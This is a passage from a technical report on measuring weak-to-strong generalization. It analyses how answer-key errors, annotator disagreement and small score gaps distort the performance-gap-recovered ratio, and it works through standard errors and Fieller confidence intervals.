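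The study also reports large changes in ranking. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th to joint first when only sound questions counted. Some other changes are too large for faulty questions to explain. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0.37 to 0.94 on human sexuality. For faulty questions alone to cause that, they would have to make up at least 60% of the questions, a higher share than in any subject. The scores for all questions came from a separate leaderboard, HELM, so differences in how the tests were run probably explain part of the change.

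Ambiguous questions are far more common than wrong keys in older, easier benchmarks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen of these benchmarks by giving every question to several leading models and inspecting each question that any model missed. They corrected the key if the question was sound and otherwise removed the question. Their counts add up to 310 removed questions and 26 corrected keys out of 3,062, excluding one image dataset whose labels they had to redo completely. Reading comprehension was the worst category, mostly because the questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer.

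Ambiguous questions can bias PGR in much the same way as systematic errors in the key. A model trained on a dataset may learn its conventions, such as how literally to read a question, and so match the key more often than an equally capable model that wasn't trained on it. Whether that counts as skill depends on what the test is meant to measure.

In Land and Bikel's data, mislabelled items formed a separate group rather than simply being the hardest items. Even the most capable models rarely matched the key on them, whereas capable models could answer most correctly labelled items, including difficult ones. Many of the errors came from mechanical labelling rules or from older datasets whose labels the new benchmark had copied without checking.

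### What audits of recent models add

Current models score so highly on some tests that faulty items make up most of their apparent mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists examined 152 apparent failures on three benchmarks drawn from public sources. They attributed 148 to the benchmark or the automatic grader and four to the model. On two of the benchmarks, most of the faults were grader errors, while on the third, UGPhysics, 18 of the 22 faults were errors in the benchmark itself.

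On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, the corrections raised OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 47.3% to 78.7% and Anthropic's Fable 5 from 47.0% to 75.7%. The gap between them grew from a quarter of a point to three points. If one of these models were the baseline and the other the ceiling, the original grading would have hidden nearly all of that gap.

In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys of 612 medical exam questions. Almost all were questions that four leading models disagreed on or that all twelve tested models missed. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, rejected it for 125 of them. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. Because all the scores rose by similar amounts, the difference between any two models changed by at most about a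 point. That would hardly affect a PGR with a 20-point gap, but it could change a five-point gap by a fifth.

### Errors that audits miss

Nearly all of these audits began with items on which models disagreed with the key. This saves much work, but it misses the errors that strong models share, which are the most likely to inflate a strong model's score. Vendrow and colleagues call their counts a lower bound for this reason. Estimates of strong models' accuracy on mis-keyed items based on such audits are therefore likely to be too high.

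Northcutt and colleagues had experts check some ImageNet photographs that the algorithm had not flagged. The experts found problems with 16% of the labels, mostly because the photograph also showed something else or fitted neither of the labels offered. For 3.2% of the photographs, the key was wrong and the alternative label was right, compared with 17.7% of the flagged photographs in the same review. Weighting these two rates by the numbers of unflagged and flagged photographs gives an overall rate of roughly 4.8% for clear errors, well above the 2.9% used earlier. More than half of those errors would be in photographs that the algorithm had not flagged.

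Disagreement with the key can also mislead in the opposite direction, because models often agree on a wrong answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks that flagged a question whenever at least half of the models chose the same answer instead of the keyed one. GPT-5.4 then checked flagged questions against official sources and found the key wrong in only 23.8% of those it checked. In the medical audit, by contrast, both reviewers rejected the key for 59 of the 94 questions that all twelve models missed and at least eight answered identically. In the cybersecurity case, replacing the key with the models' majority answer would have introduced more errors than it removed, and the new errors would all be ones that strong models share.

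## What happens when the ceiling model is trained on flawed labels?

Errors in the ceiling model's training labels can raise or lower PGR. Random errors tend to make the ceiling model worse, which shrinks the gap and raises PGR, sometimes above 1. When the errors are systematic, the ceiling model learns to repeat the annotators' mistakes. If the same annotators wrote the answer key, those mistakes are marked correct, which raises the ceiling model's score and lowers PGR for a student that is right where the annotators are wrong.

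### Random errors and ratios above 1

In the earlier example, the weak supervisor, student and ceiling model score 70%, 80% and 90%, for a PGR of 0.5. Suppose the answer key is perfect, but random errors in the training labels lower the ceiling model's score to 84%. The student still beats the supervisor by 10 points, but the full gap is now 14 points instead of 20, so the PGR rises to 0.71. If the ceiling model scores only 78%, the PGR is 1.25, although the student is no better in either case. Random errors in the answer key, by contrast, do not change the expected ratio.

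The weak supervisor also learns from the reference labels. If the errors make it worse too, the gap between it and the ceiling shrinks by less than if only the ceiling got worse, and the student has worse labels to learn from. For example, if the weak supervisor scores 66%, the student 74% and the ceiling 84%, PGR is 0.44, below the original figure.

Random label errors tend to harm a model less when it has more training data, because they average out over many examples. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on reward models, cites a theoretical result by Im and Li that moderate noise need not prevent effective learning if the data is well structured. The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), researchers trained models with labels for which of two preferences was stronger. The models got worse as the researchers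 flipped more labels at random, but the method still performed well when most of the flips were on close calls, where real annotators are most likely to disagree.

An experiment from early 2024 shows noisy labels pushing a similar ratio above 1. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked whether a model trained on easy questions could answer hard ones as well as a model trained on hard questions. They measured this by the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

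SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three scores come from the same hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" refer to the training data, and "Unsupervised" is the same model's score without training on the task. PGR uses a weaker model's score as the baseline instead. Hase and colleagues preferred their baseline because a strong model with no training on the task can greatly outperform a trained weak one, as it did in their experiments. With Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%.

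They then added errors to the training labels, assuming that annotators mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. They thought this plausible because estimates of expert accuracy were about 90% for MMLU but at most 72% for the harder GPQA. On college-level science and mathematics questions, the model trained on high-school questions did better than the model trained on hard questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Beyond that point, SGR exceeds 1 as long as the hard data still helps at all, because the model used as the ceiling now scores lower than the one trained on easy questions. The training sets had only 160 questions, so the errors had little chance to average out, and a model trained on more data might tolerate more of them.

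### Methods that match or beat human labels

Some newer methods use no external labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It also enforces simple logical rules, such as that A can't be better than B if B is better than A. The researchers then finetuned the model on the resulting labels.

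The table compares the results with ordinary training on three tasks. The last column applies the SGR formula to the published scores, with ICM in place of easy data. The untrained scores are approximate.

| Task | Untrained model | Trained on external labels | Trained with ICM | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting false answers (TruthfulQA) | 60% | 92.0% | 90.9% | 0.97 |
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 48% | 78.1% | 77.0% | 0.96 |
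| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 50% | 65.5% | 68.0% | 1.16 |

On Alpaca, the ceiling model learned from one person's preference for each pair of replies but was tested against a majority vote of four people. Its training labels were therefore noisier than the test key, which is a likely reason the ratio was above 1. On the other two tasks, where answers are more clearly right or wrong, ICM came close to the ceiling but did not pass it.

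Wen and colleagues also tested whether the models simply tolerated wrong labels. They made a second set of labels as accurate as ICM's but with random errors, and models prompted with those did substantially worse. This is compatible with the SciQ experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which random errors did less harm than predictable ones. ICM's errors come from the model itself, which would probably make many of them anyway, so they do little further damage. The errors in the SciQ experiment came from a weaker supervisor, and the student could learn new mistakes from them. The ICM comparison also used examples in a prompt, which provide less data for averaging out random errors.

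Whether ICM beats human labels depends on the number of human labels. In a test with Anthropic's production data, a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs by 6% on average. The human-supervised model did better when it had 5,000 labels. The same method could therefore have a PGR above or below 1 depending on how many labels the researchers gave the ceiling model.

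Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about methods of this kind. Their follow-up study, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argues that the usual test datasets are too convenient, because truth is the most prominent feature in them, right and wrong examples are balanced, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets without these advantages. In one, the model had to judge whether political statements were accurate, and most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning instead. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. A ratio near 1 on a convenient dataset may therefore be a poor guide to performance on harder cases, even if its ceiling is sound.

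### When the ceiling model learns the annotators' habits

Annotators' errors are often not random. Suppose the annotators who label preference data favor long replies, and so choose the worse reply in 100 of a test's 1,000 pairs. The weak supervisor and the ceiling model both learned from these annotators, so each picks the better reply in only 30 of those 100 pairs. The student did not learn to favor long replies and picks the better reply in 80 of them. Over the whole test, the true scores are 700 for the weak supervisor, 800 for the student and 900 for the ceiling model.

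Against the annotators' key, the weak supervisor's score rises to 740 and the ceiling model's to 940, while the student's falls to 740. The observed PGR is 0, although the student actually recovered half the gap. If the student had the same true score but shared the habit as strongly as the other two, all three scores would rise by 40 and the observed PGR would be 0.5. The observed PGR therefore depends on how much of the habit the student picks up from its supervisor.

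If the supervisor prefers long replies, the student will probably pick up some of that preference, because it is about as easy to learn as any. On every task Burns and colleagues tried, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them, and the confidence loss reduced copying further. Less copying would raise a student's score under an accurate key, but lower it under a key that contains the supervisor's mistakes.

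The labels could also reflect a preference that nobody could guess without seeing them. Wen and colleagues constructed such a case using pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. A ceiling model trained on enough of those labels would presumably learn the rule, so a PGR of 0 on this task would not measure how well the student judges poetry.

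### How often people agree about preferences

Preference labels leave a lot of room for both kinds of error. Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, and published agreement rates are mostly around 70%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons between summaries, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the rate was 72.6% among the labellers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. University graduates who compared replies to 11 kinds of instruction for *HREF* (2024) agreed 67.0% of the time. In *RMB* (2024), students agreed on 70% of judgements about helpfulness but 86% of those about harmlessness. The lowest of these rates is from *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional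 intelligence, where three raters agreed on an average of 57.6% of choices and one pair of raters on only 49.1%.

The chip maker NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets appear to have much more reliable labels, but the agreement score reported in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) leaves out some of the annotators' disagreements. The score is a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890, where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements are penalised more than small ones. The researchers calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely.

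In the previous version of the dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.489 before filtering. Keeping each pair's three closest judgements and dropping the 10% of pairs with the widest spread raised it to 0.843. Leaving out pairs whose average preference rounded to zero (22% of the samples) raised it to 0.878. Similar steps raised kappa for the helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024) from 0.465 to 0.706. Keeping the closest judgements would raise kappa even if people answered at random, so the unfiltered figures are better evidence of how far people agree. A test key made from the filtered data may well have fewer errors, but a PGR measured with it covers only the pairs that people found easy to agree on.

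*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) re-examined all the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 24% of pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The figure was 39% in MultiPref, another preference dataset. In samples of these disagreements, the length of the replies played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in a reply played a part in 14% and 24%. Most disagreements came from differences in taste or unclear requests rather than carelessness.

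This makes it hard to define a mis-keyed item in preference data. One workable definition is a pair where the key differs from what most of the relevant people would choose. A majority vote then removes some errors. In the summarisation study, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But voting can't correct for a taste that most annotators share and the wider public doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models learned to favour one reply about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

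### Can label errors explain the weak reward-modelling result?

In the original weak-to-strong experiment, reward modelling had a PGR of only about 10%. Its training labels and answer key both came from human preferences, and even the largest ceiling models reached only about 70% accuracy. The accuracies Burns and colleagues plotted range from roughly 60% to 72%, so the gap was not much more than ten points, and a PGR of 10% meant an improvement of about one point.

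A ceiling of 70% could be close to the best possible accuracy or far below it. The InstructGPT labellers' agreement rate of 72.6% gives a rough idea of the best possible accuracy, though the ChatGPT data may differ. If every pair were equally disputed, that rate would mean about 84% of people favoured the same reply in each pair, so a perfect model would match a random labeller about 84% of the time. If people instead agreed completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, a perfect model would match a random labeller only 72.6% of the time. Newer reward models still score within this range on general conversation. In *DualEval* (2026), the better of two reward models predicted the human choice for 74.2% of general prompts, but 87.5% of mathematics prompts.

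Random disagreement does not explain the low PGR. Its effect cancels out on average in the answer key, and in the training labels it would more likely have raised PGR by lowering the ceiling model's performance, unless it weakened the supervisor enough to offset this.

The performance gap recovered score could fall if the ceiling model learns its labellers' tastes, and the InstructGPT study offers a way to estimate by how much. The study split its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of the labellers who supplied their training data, and 69.6% accurate for the others. About 2.8 points of a reward model's accuracy therefore came from learning the tastes of its particular labellers.

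Suppose the scores in the weak-to-strong experiment were 60%, 61% and 70%, for a PGR of 0.10. The table shows what would happen if 2.8 points of some of these scores were due to taste and a different group marked the test.

| Models that lose 2.8 points | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 61.0% | 70.0% | 0.10 |
| Ceiling model only | 60.0% | 61.0% | 67.2% | 0.14 |
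| Weak supervisor and ceiling model | 57.2% | 61.0% | 67.2% | 0.38 |
| All three | 57.2% | 58.2% | 67.2% | 0.10 |

Labellers' taste could have a large effect only if the weak supervisor had learned it and the student had not. But the student probably picked up some of whatever taste the supervisor had learned, since its only labels came from the supervisor and students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Even so, 2.8 points probably underestimates the effect of taste, because all five groups of labellers belonged to one team that had passed the same screening test, and the comparison would not detect any taste the whole team shared. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

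The main rival explanation is that the students generalised poorly. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models may not already represent which reply people prefer, so weak labels have little to draw out. To test this, they first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, good and bad alike, without showing it any human ratings, and then finetuned it on the weak labels. This extra step, which they call generative finetuning, improved both the student and the ceiling model, so they compared the student with a ceiling model that had gone through the same step. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

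This is good evidence that label errors are not the whole explanation, because the human labels and the answer key stayed the same while PGR roughly doubled or tripled. The size of the increase is harder to interpret because the weak supervisor did not get the extra training. If the student and the ceiling model both gain one point while the supervisor's score stays the same, the PGR in the example goes from 0.10 to 0.18. So PGR can rise even when the student gets no closer to the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues listed the difference between reward modelling and the language tasks as an open question. The available figures suggest that taste contributed, but less than poor generalisation did. A test marked by people who had not helped to train any of the models would show how much each contributed.

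### Using reference labels to decide when to stop

Reference labels can also affect PGR when researchers use them to decide how long to train the student. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, stopping each student at its best score on these labels, rather than training to the end, added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks and 5 points on reward modelling. Reward-modelling students much larger than their supervisors often peaked before seeing all the training data once. For language-task students much larger than their supervisors, using reference labels instead of weak labels to choose the stopping point added about 15 points with plain finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

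Part of the gain may be luck, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high. Burns and colleagues note that their best accuracies may be slightly overstated for this reason. With a ten-point gap, 5 points of PGR is only half a point of accuracy. Even on a test with about 9,500 comparisons, a single score near 61% has a standard error of half a point, although scores from the same student on the same items will vary less relative to each other.

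Random errors in the reference labels probably do little harm to the choice of stopping point, since Toner and Storkey found that noisy labels usually worked about as well as clean ones for this purpose. Systematic errors are more of a problem. If the supervisor has learned the annotators' preference for long replies, a student that starts to copy it will score higher against the answer key while its true accuracy falls. Researchers who stop at the highest score would then train for too long and keep a student that has copied more of that preference.

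## Why does the ratio become unstable when the gap is small?

PGR becomes unstable when the gap is small because dividing by the gap magnifies any error in the scores. If luck on the test raises a student's score by one point, PGR rises by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is two points. The weak supervisor's and ceiling model's scores depend on luck too, and errors in them also change the gap.

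### The standard error of PGR

A test is a sample of the questions that researchers could have asked, and the standard error of a score measures how much the score typically varies between such samples. For a model with accuracy A on n independent items, the standard error is √(A(1 − A)/n), or about 1.3 percentage points for an accuracy of 0.8 on 1,000 items.

Write R for the true PGR. If the errors in the three scores are small compared with the gap, then

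standard error of PGR ≈ standard error of [S − (1 − R)W − RC] / (C − W)

W has the weight 1 − R because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of PGR. If the weak supervisor scores too high by chance, the student's improvement and the gap both look smaller, and the two effects partly cancel. They cancel completely when R is 1, so only chance errors in the student's and ceiling model's scores affect PGR. When R is 0, chance errors in the ceiling model's score have no effect. Treating the improvement and the gap as unrelated would overstate the standard error by about 30% at R = 0.5.

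If the errors in the three scores are independent and R is 0.5, the variance of the expression in brackets is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 times that of a single score. With 1,000 items and accuracies near 0.8, the expression has a standard error of about 1.55 points. The standard error of PGR is therefore 0.08 for a gap of 20 points, 0.31 for five points and 0.77 for two. To measure PGR as precisely as with a 20-point gap, researchers would need 16 times as many items for a five-point gap and 100 times as many for a two-point gap.

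### Scoring all three models on the same items

Errors are independent if each model takes a different test. Researchers normally give all the models the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide, recommends comparing two models through their differences on each question rather than through their overall scores (*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls these "paired differences"). The same idea works for PGR. Let w, s and c be 1 if the weak supervisor, student and ceiling model get an item right, and 0 if they get it wrong. Then calculate, for each item,

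d = s − (1 − R)w − Rc

The standard error of PGR is the standard deviation of d, divided by √n and by the gap. An item's d is 0 if all three models get it right or all three get it wrong, so only items that some models get right and others get wrong add to the uncertainty.

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 775 of 1,000 questions correctly, the student 800 and the ceiling model 825, so that PGR is 0.5. For each question, let d be the student's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the average of the other two models' scores. All three models are right on 715 questions and wrong on 115, so d is 0 on those. On another 150, the weak supervisor and the ceiling model differ, so d is 0.5 or −0.5. On the last 20, the student differs from both, so d is 1 or −1. The squares of d add up to 57.5. Dividing the square root of that sum by the 50-question gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling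 model gives PGR a standard error of 0.15, about half the 0.31 it would be if the models' errors were independent.

The standard error of PGR is smallest when the student correctly answers every question the weak supervisor does, and the ceiling model correctly answers every question the student does. PGR is then the share of the questions in the gap that the student answers correctly, and its standard error is √(R(1 − R)/(n × gap)). In the example, the gap contains 50 questions, so this minimum is 0.07. The minimum is useful for published results because it can be calculated from just the three accuracies and the size of the test. The actual standard error usually lies between this minimum and the figure for independent errors.

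Some of the noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. It finds that averaging several answers to each question, together with paired comparison, can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected.

These formulas also hold only if the items are independent. For example, a model that misunderstands a multiple-choice question may fail every yes-or-no item that Burns and colleagues made from it. In the worst case, 1,000 items made from 250 questions carry little more information than 250 independent items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem, several paraphrases of one question, by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.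 It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

### Why the approximation fails near zero

The formula for PGR's standard error is reliable only when the gap is much larger than the gap's standard error. With 1,000 items, accuracies near 0.8 and independent errors, the gap has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the true gap is two points, the ceiling model scores no higher than the weak supervisor on about 13% of tests. PGR is undefined if they tie, and if the ceiling model scores lower, a student that beat its supervisor gets a negative PGR.

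*Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains why the usual statistics fail when the gap is small. If the denominator is normally distributed, the ratio has no finite mean or variance, because denominators very close to zero produce ratios too large to average out. In the extreme case, where the numerator and denominator are independent and both centred on zero, the average of many ratios is no more precise than a single one. Test scores are counts, so a measured gap can't be arbitrarily close to zero, but it can be as small as one item, or exactly zero.

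Even when the gap is safely above zero, noise tends to push a high PGR higher and a low one lower. With a five-point gap and the same assumptions as before, the standard second-order correction suggests that a true PGR of 0.9 will come out about 0.05 too high on average.

Franz's simulations suggest that the simple approximation is safe if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. In the running example, this requires a gap of at least 5.4 points.

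### Fieller intervals

A better method for small gaps comes from the statistician Fieller, who developed it in papers from 1932 to 1954. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, restate his result and give a simple proof. Fieller's method avoids dividing by the gap. For each possible PGR, r, it asks whether the scores are compatible with S − W being r times C − W. The 95% interval contains every r for which

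|S − (1 − r)W − rC| ≤ 1.96 × standard error of [S − (1 − r)W − rC]

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in r. Take a five-point gap of which the student has recovered 2.5 points, again with 1,000 items, accuracies near 0.8 and independent errors. Each score has a variance of 0.00016, so

(0.025 − 0.05r)² ≤ 1.96² × 0.00016 × (2 − 2r + 2r²)

This simplifies to r² − r − 0.476 ≤ 0, so r can be anything from −0.35 to 1.35. The table compares intervals computed this way with those from the simple approximation, for three gaps and a measured PGR of 0.5.

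| Gap | Standard error | Simple 95% interval | Fieller 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.08 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 5 points | 0.31 | −0.11 to 1.11 | −0.35 to 1.35 |
| 2 points | 0.77 | −1.02 to 2.02 | every possible value |

Scoring the models on the same items can make the estimated ratio much more precise. The Fieller interval for the five-point gap narrows to 0.16–0.84 with the pattern of answers described earlier, in which the models differ on 170 questions.

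The interval is unbounded whenever the gap is not significantly different from zero, which in the table's setting means a gap below about 3.5 points. An unbounded interval can still exclude some values. For example, if the student beats the weak supervisor by six points but the ceiling model beats it by only three, the interval consists of everything above 0.89 and everything below −8.1. The student has clearly improved, so PGR can be negative only if the ceiling model is really worse than the weak supervisor, which a measured gap of three points does not rule out.

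Von Luxburg and Franz also explain this geometrically. The gap is on the horizontal axis and the student's improvement is on the vertical axis, so PGR is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point. An ellipse around the point represents the uncertainty. The Fieller interval contains the slopes of all the lines through the origin that touch or cross the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, some of those lines are vertical or nearly vertical, so their slopes have no limit.

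Fieller's method can give an interval that excludes nothing, and no other method can avoid this problem. If the true gap could be arbitrarily close to zero, the true ratio could be arbitrarily large, and an interval with finite ends would sometimes miss it. Koschat (1987), in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution*, proved that no procedure can guarantee both a bounded interval and a stated confidence level for the ratio of two normal means. He also showed that, within a large class of sensible procedures, only Fieller's has exactly the stated coverage. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables and Related Models*, proved a similar result for a wider family of problems.

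The same limit applies to the ordinary bootstrap, in which researchers draw many random samples from the test items and recalculate the ratio for each. Franz found that it works well when the denominator is clearly different from zero but fails otherwise. Reporting only the intervals that turn out finite doesn't help either. Tsao (1998) showed that this practice can reduce the guaranteed coverage to zero under some conditions, and studies that drop datasets for lack of a gap may have a similar problem.

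It is easier to rank methods than to measure how much of the gap each one recovers. If two students have the same weak supervisor and ceiling model, their PGRs differ by (S₁ − S₂)/(C − W). As long as the ceiling model is more accurate than the weak supervisor, the more accurate student has the higher PGR, whatever the size of the gap. Ranking by PGR is then as reliable as ranking by accuracy, though a small gap can turn a trivial difference in accuracy into a large difference in PGR.

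### How random key errors reduce precision

Random errors in a two-option answer key leave the expected PGR unchanged but shrink the observed gap to 1 − 2η of its true size, where η is the key's error rate. When all three models answer the same items, a mis-keyed item reverses every model's mark, so the difference between any two models' marks changes sign but not size. The scores are therefore as noisy as before, and dividing the same noise by a smaller gap makes PGR less precise.

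The standard error of PGR therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η). To offset this, the test must be 1/(1 − 2η)² times as large, which is 1.23 times at a key error rate of 5%, 1.56 times at 10% and 4 times at 25%. If the errors were random, the 21.2% rate that Nahum and colleagues found in a dialogue dataset would require about three times as many items. In the example with 170 dividing questions, the standard error rises from 0.15 to 0.17 with 5% of items mis-keyed, and to 0.30 with 25%.

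The loss is slightly greater when the errors in the scores are independent, because random key errors pull accuracies towards 50%, where they vary more. On 1,000 items, the smallest true gap that would typically reach significance rises from 3.5 points with a perfect key to about 4.1 points with 5% of items mis-keyed and about 8.4 points with 25%. The loss is smaller on tests with more answer options. With four options and 5% of items mis-keyed, the gap shrinks only to 0.93 times its true size, so the test needs to be about 1.15 times as large.

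Adding more items to a test doesn't correct systematic errors in its key. In the earlier example where only the ceiling model shares the key's errors, the true PGR is 0.5 but the observed PGR is 0.375. On a test of 10,000 items, the 95% interval would run from about 0.33 to 0.42 even with independent errors, so it would exclude the true value of 0.5.

### The ImageNet results

Burns and colleagues' image experiment shows how much precision depends on the gap, because it used the same weak supervisor, AlexNet, with two different strong models. For each strong model, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of a network that had learned from images without labels. They tested on 10,000 images and published no error bars. The table applies the formulas above to the accuracies they reported.

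| Strong model | Gap | PGR | Smallest possible standard error | Standard error, independent errors | Fieller interval, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.1 points | 0.578 | 0.019 | 0.084 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| ViT-B/8 | 18.3 points | 0.415 | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.35 to 0.48 |

The two PGRs differ by 0.16. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.085, and the difference would fall just short of statistical significance. The models were tested on the same images, so the actual standard error is probably smaller, and the ranking is probably not due to chance in which images were tested. But the first PGR is much less precise than a reader would assume from a figure like "57.8%". These intervals also don't account for variation between training runs, and the label errors discussed earlier could shift the first PGR by up to about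 0.12.

### The same models on 500 and 5,000 problems

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test, because it scored the same models on a small and a large set of mathematics problems. The study trained a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on answers from a 7-billion-parameter one. It first kept only the answers that the small model gave consistently, then had the partly trained large model answer the discarded questions. The main results for MATH, a set of competition problems, use 500 test problems, but the DeepSeek models were also scored on the full test set of 5,000. The table shows the version that did best on the 500 problems. The last row is calculated from the published accuracies.

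| | 500 problems | 5,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 11.4% | 9.34% |
| Student | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| Ceiling model | 19.6% | 20.12% |
| Gap | 8.2 points | 10.78 points |
| PGR | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| Fieller interval, independent errors | 0.72 to 2.55 | 0.93 to 1.24 |

The student's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points on the larger test, but its PGR fell by 0.20. More than half of this drop came from changes in the baseline scores. Even if the student had scored 21.8% again, its PGR would have fallen to 1.16.

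Shi and colleagues tested thirteen versions of the student in this way. Twelve had a lower PGR on the larger test, and the number with a PGR above 1 fell from seven to three. All thirteen PGRs use the same weak supervisor and ceiling scores, so a chance error in either score shifts them all together. The seven PGRs above 1 on the small test were therefore much weaker evidence than seven independent results would have been.

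The researchers warn that a small test can be unreliable when the gap is small. They attribute the lower PGRs mainly to the weak supervisor's lower score and conclude that the 500 problems can reliably replace the full set. This conclusion seems reasonable for telling good versions from bad ones, since the versions that did well on one test mostly did well on the other. It is less convincing for deciding whether a student has passed the ceiling model.

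### Error bars from repeated training runs

Many studies report how much PGR varies when they repeat the training with different random seeds. This captures variation from training but not uncertainty from the test. Every run uses the same test items and the same flawed key, so the spread between runs can't reveal an error that all the runs share.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained strong models on labels from one or several weak supervisors and ran each experiment three times. One experiment used a small model, Pythia-1.4B, as the supervisor and 1,000 questions from SciQ as the test. The student's accuracy was 0.775 ± 0.009 and its PGR was 0.421 ± 0.042, where ± gives the standard deviation across the three runs. The supervisor's accuracy was 0.685 and the ceiling model's was 0.898, both without error bars.

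Dividing the student's standard deviation between runs (0.009) by the gap (0.213) gives 0.042, which matches the published standard deviation of PGR. The calculation therefore appears to treat both baselines as exact. Franz calls this the "zero-variance method" and advises against it because it ignores the uncertainty in the denominator. If the supervisor and ceiling model varied as much between runs as the student did, the standard deviation of PGR would be about 0.052 instead of 0.042.

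In this case, the choice of test questions adds more error than training variation does. With 1,000 items, it gives PGR a standard error of at least 0.034, and about 0.076 if the errors are independent. Training variation contributes about 0.024 after averaging three runs. Together, they give the published PGR a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.08, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.08 to 0.16 on either side. A reader who took "± 0.042" for the full margin of error would underestimate it by a factor of two to four.

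In the same study, PGR varied more on a second task, where the gap was smaller. The models had to pick out details such as restaurant names from transcripts of spoken requests, and the gap was 0.083 with OPT-1.3B as the supervisor. With the confidence loss, the student's score again had a standard deviation of 0.009, but its PGR had a standard deviation of 0.103, more than twice as large as in the SciQ experiment. Without the confidence loss, the student's score varied much more, at 0.660 ± 0.059, and its PGR was −0.066 ± 0.715. We can't tell from those three runs whether the student recovered most of the gap or fell far below its supervisor.

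On SciQ, the best method Cui and colleagues tested had an average PGR of 0.828, against 0.768 for the runner-up, and it scored higher with every seed. The two methods' accuracies were 0.866 and 0.855, a difference of about eleven questions in a thousand. The repeated runs are good evidence that the lead on those thousand questions didn't come from a lucky training run, but they can't show whether it would hold on a different thousand.

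## How can averaging and selection make the ratios misleading?

Averaging PGRs over several tasks can mislead because one task with a tiny gap can outweigh all the others. Picking the best of many methods can also mislead, since the highest PGR is usually partly due to luck, and a small gap magnifies the effect of luck on the score.

### Four ways to combine several tasks

Suppose a study covers five tasks, each with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Four have wide gaps, but on task E the three models score within about a point of each other.

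| Task | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 0.50 |
| B | 60.0% | 69.0% | 90.0% | 0.30 |
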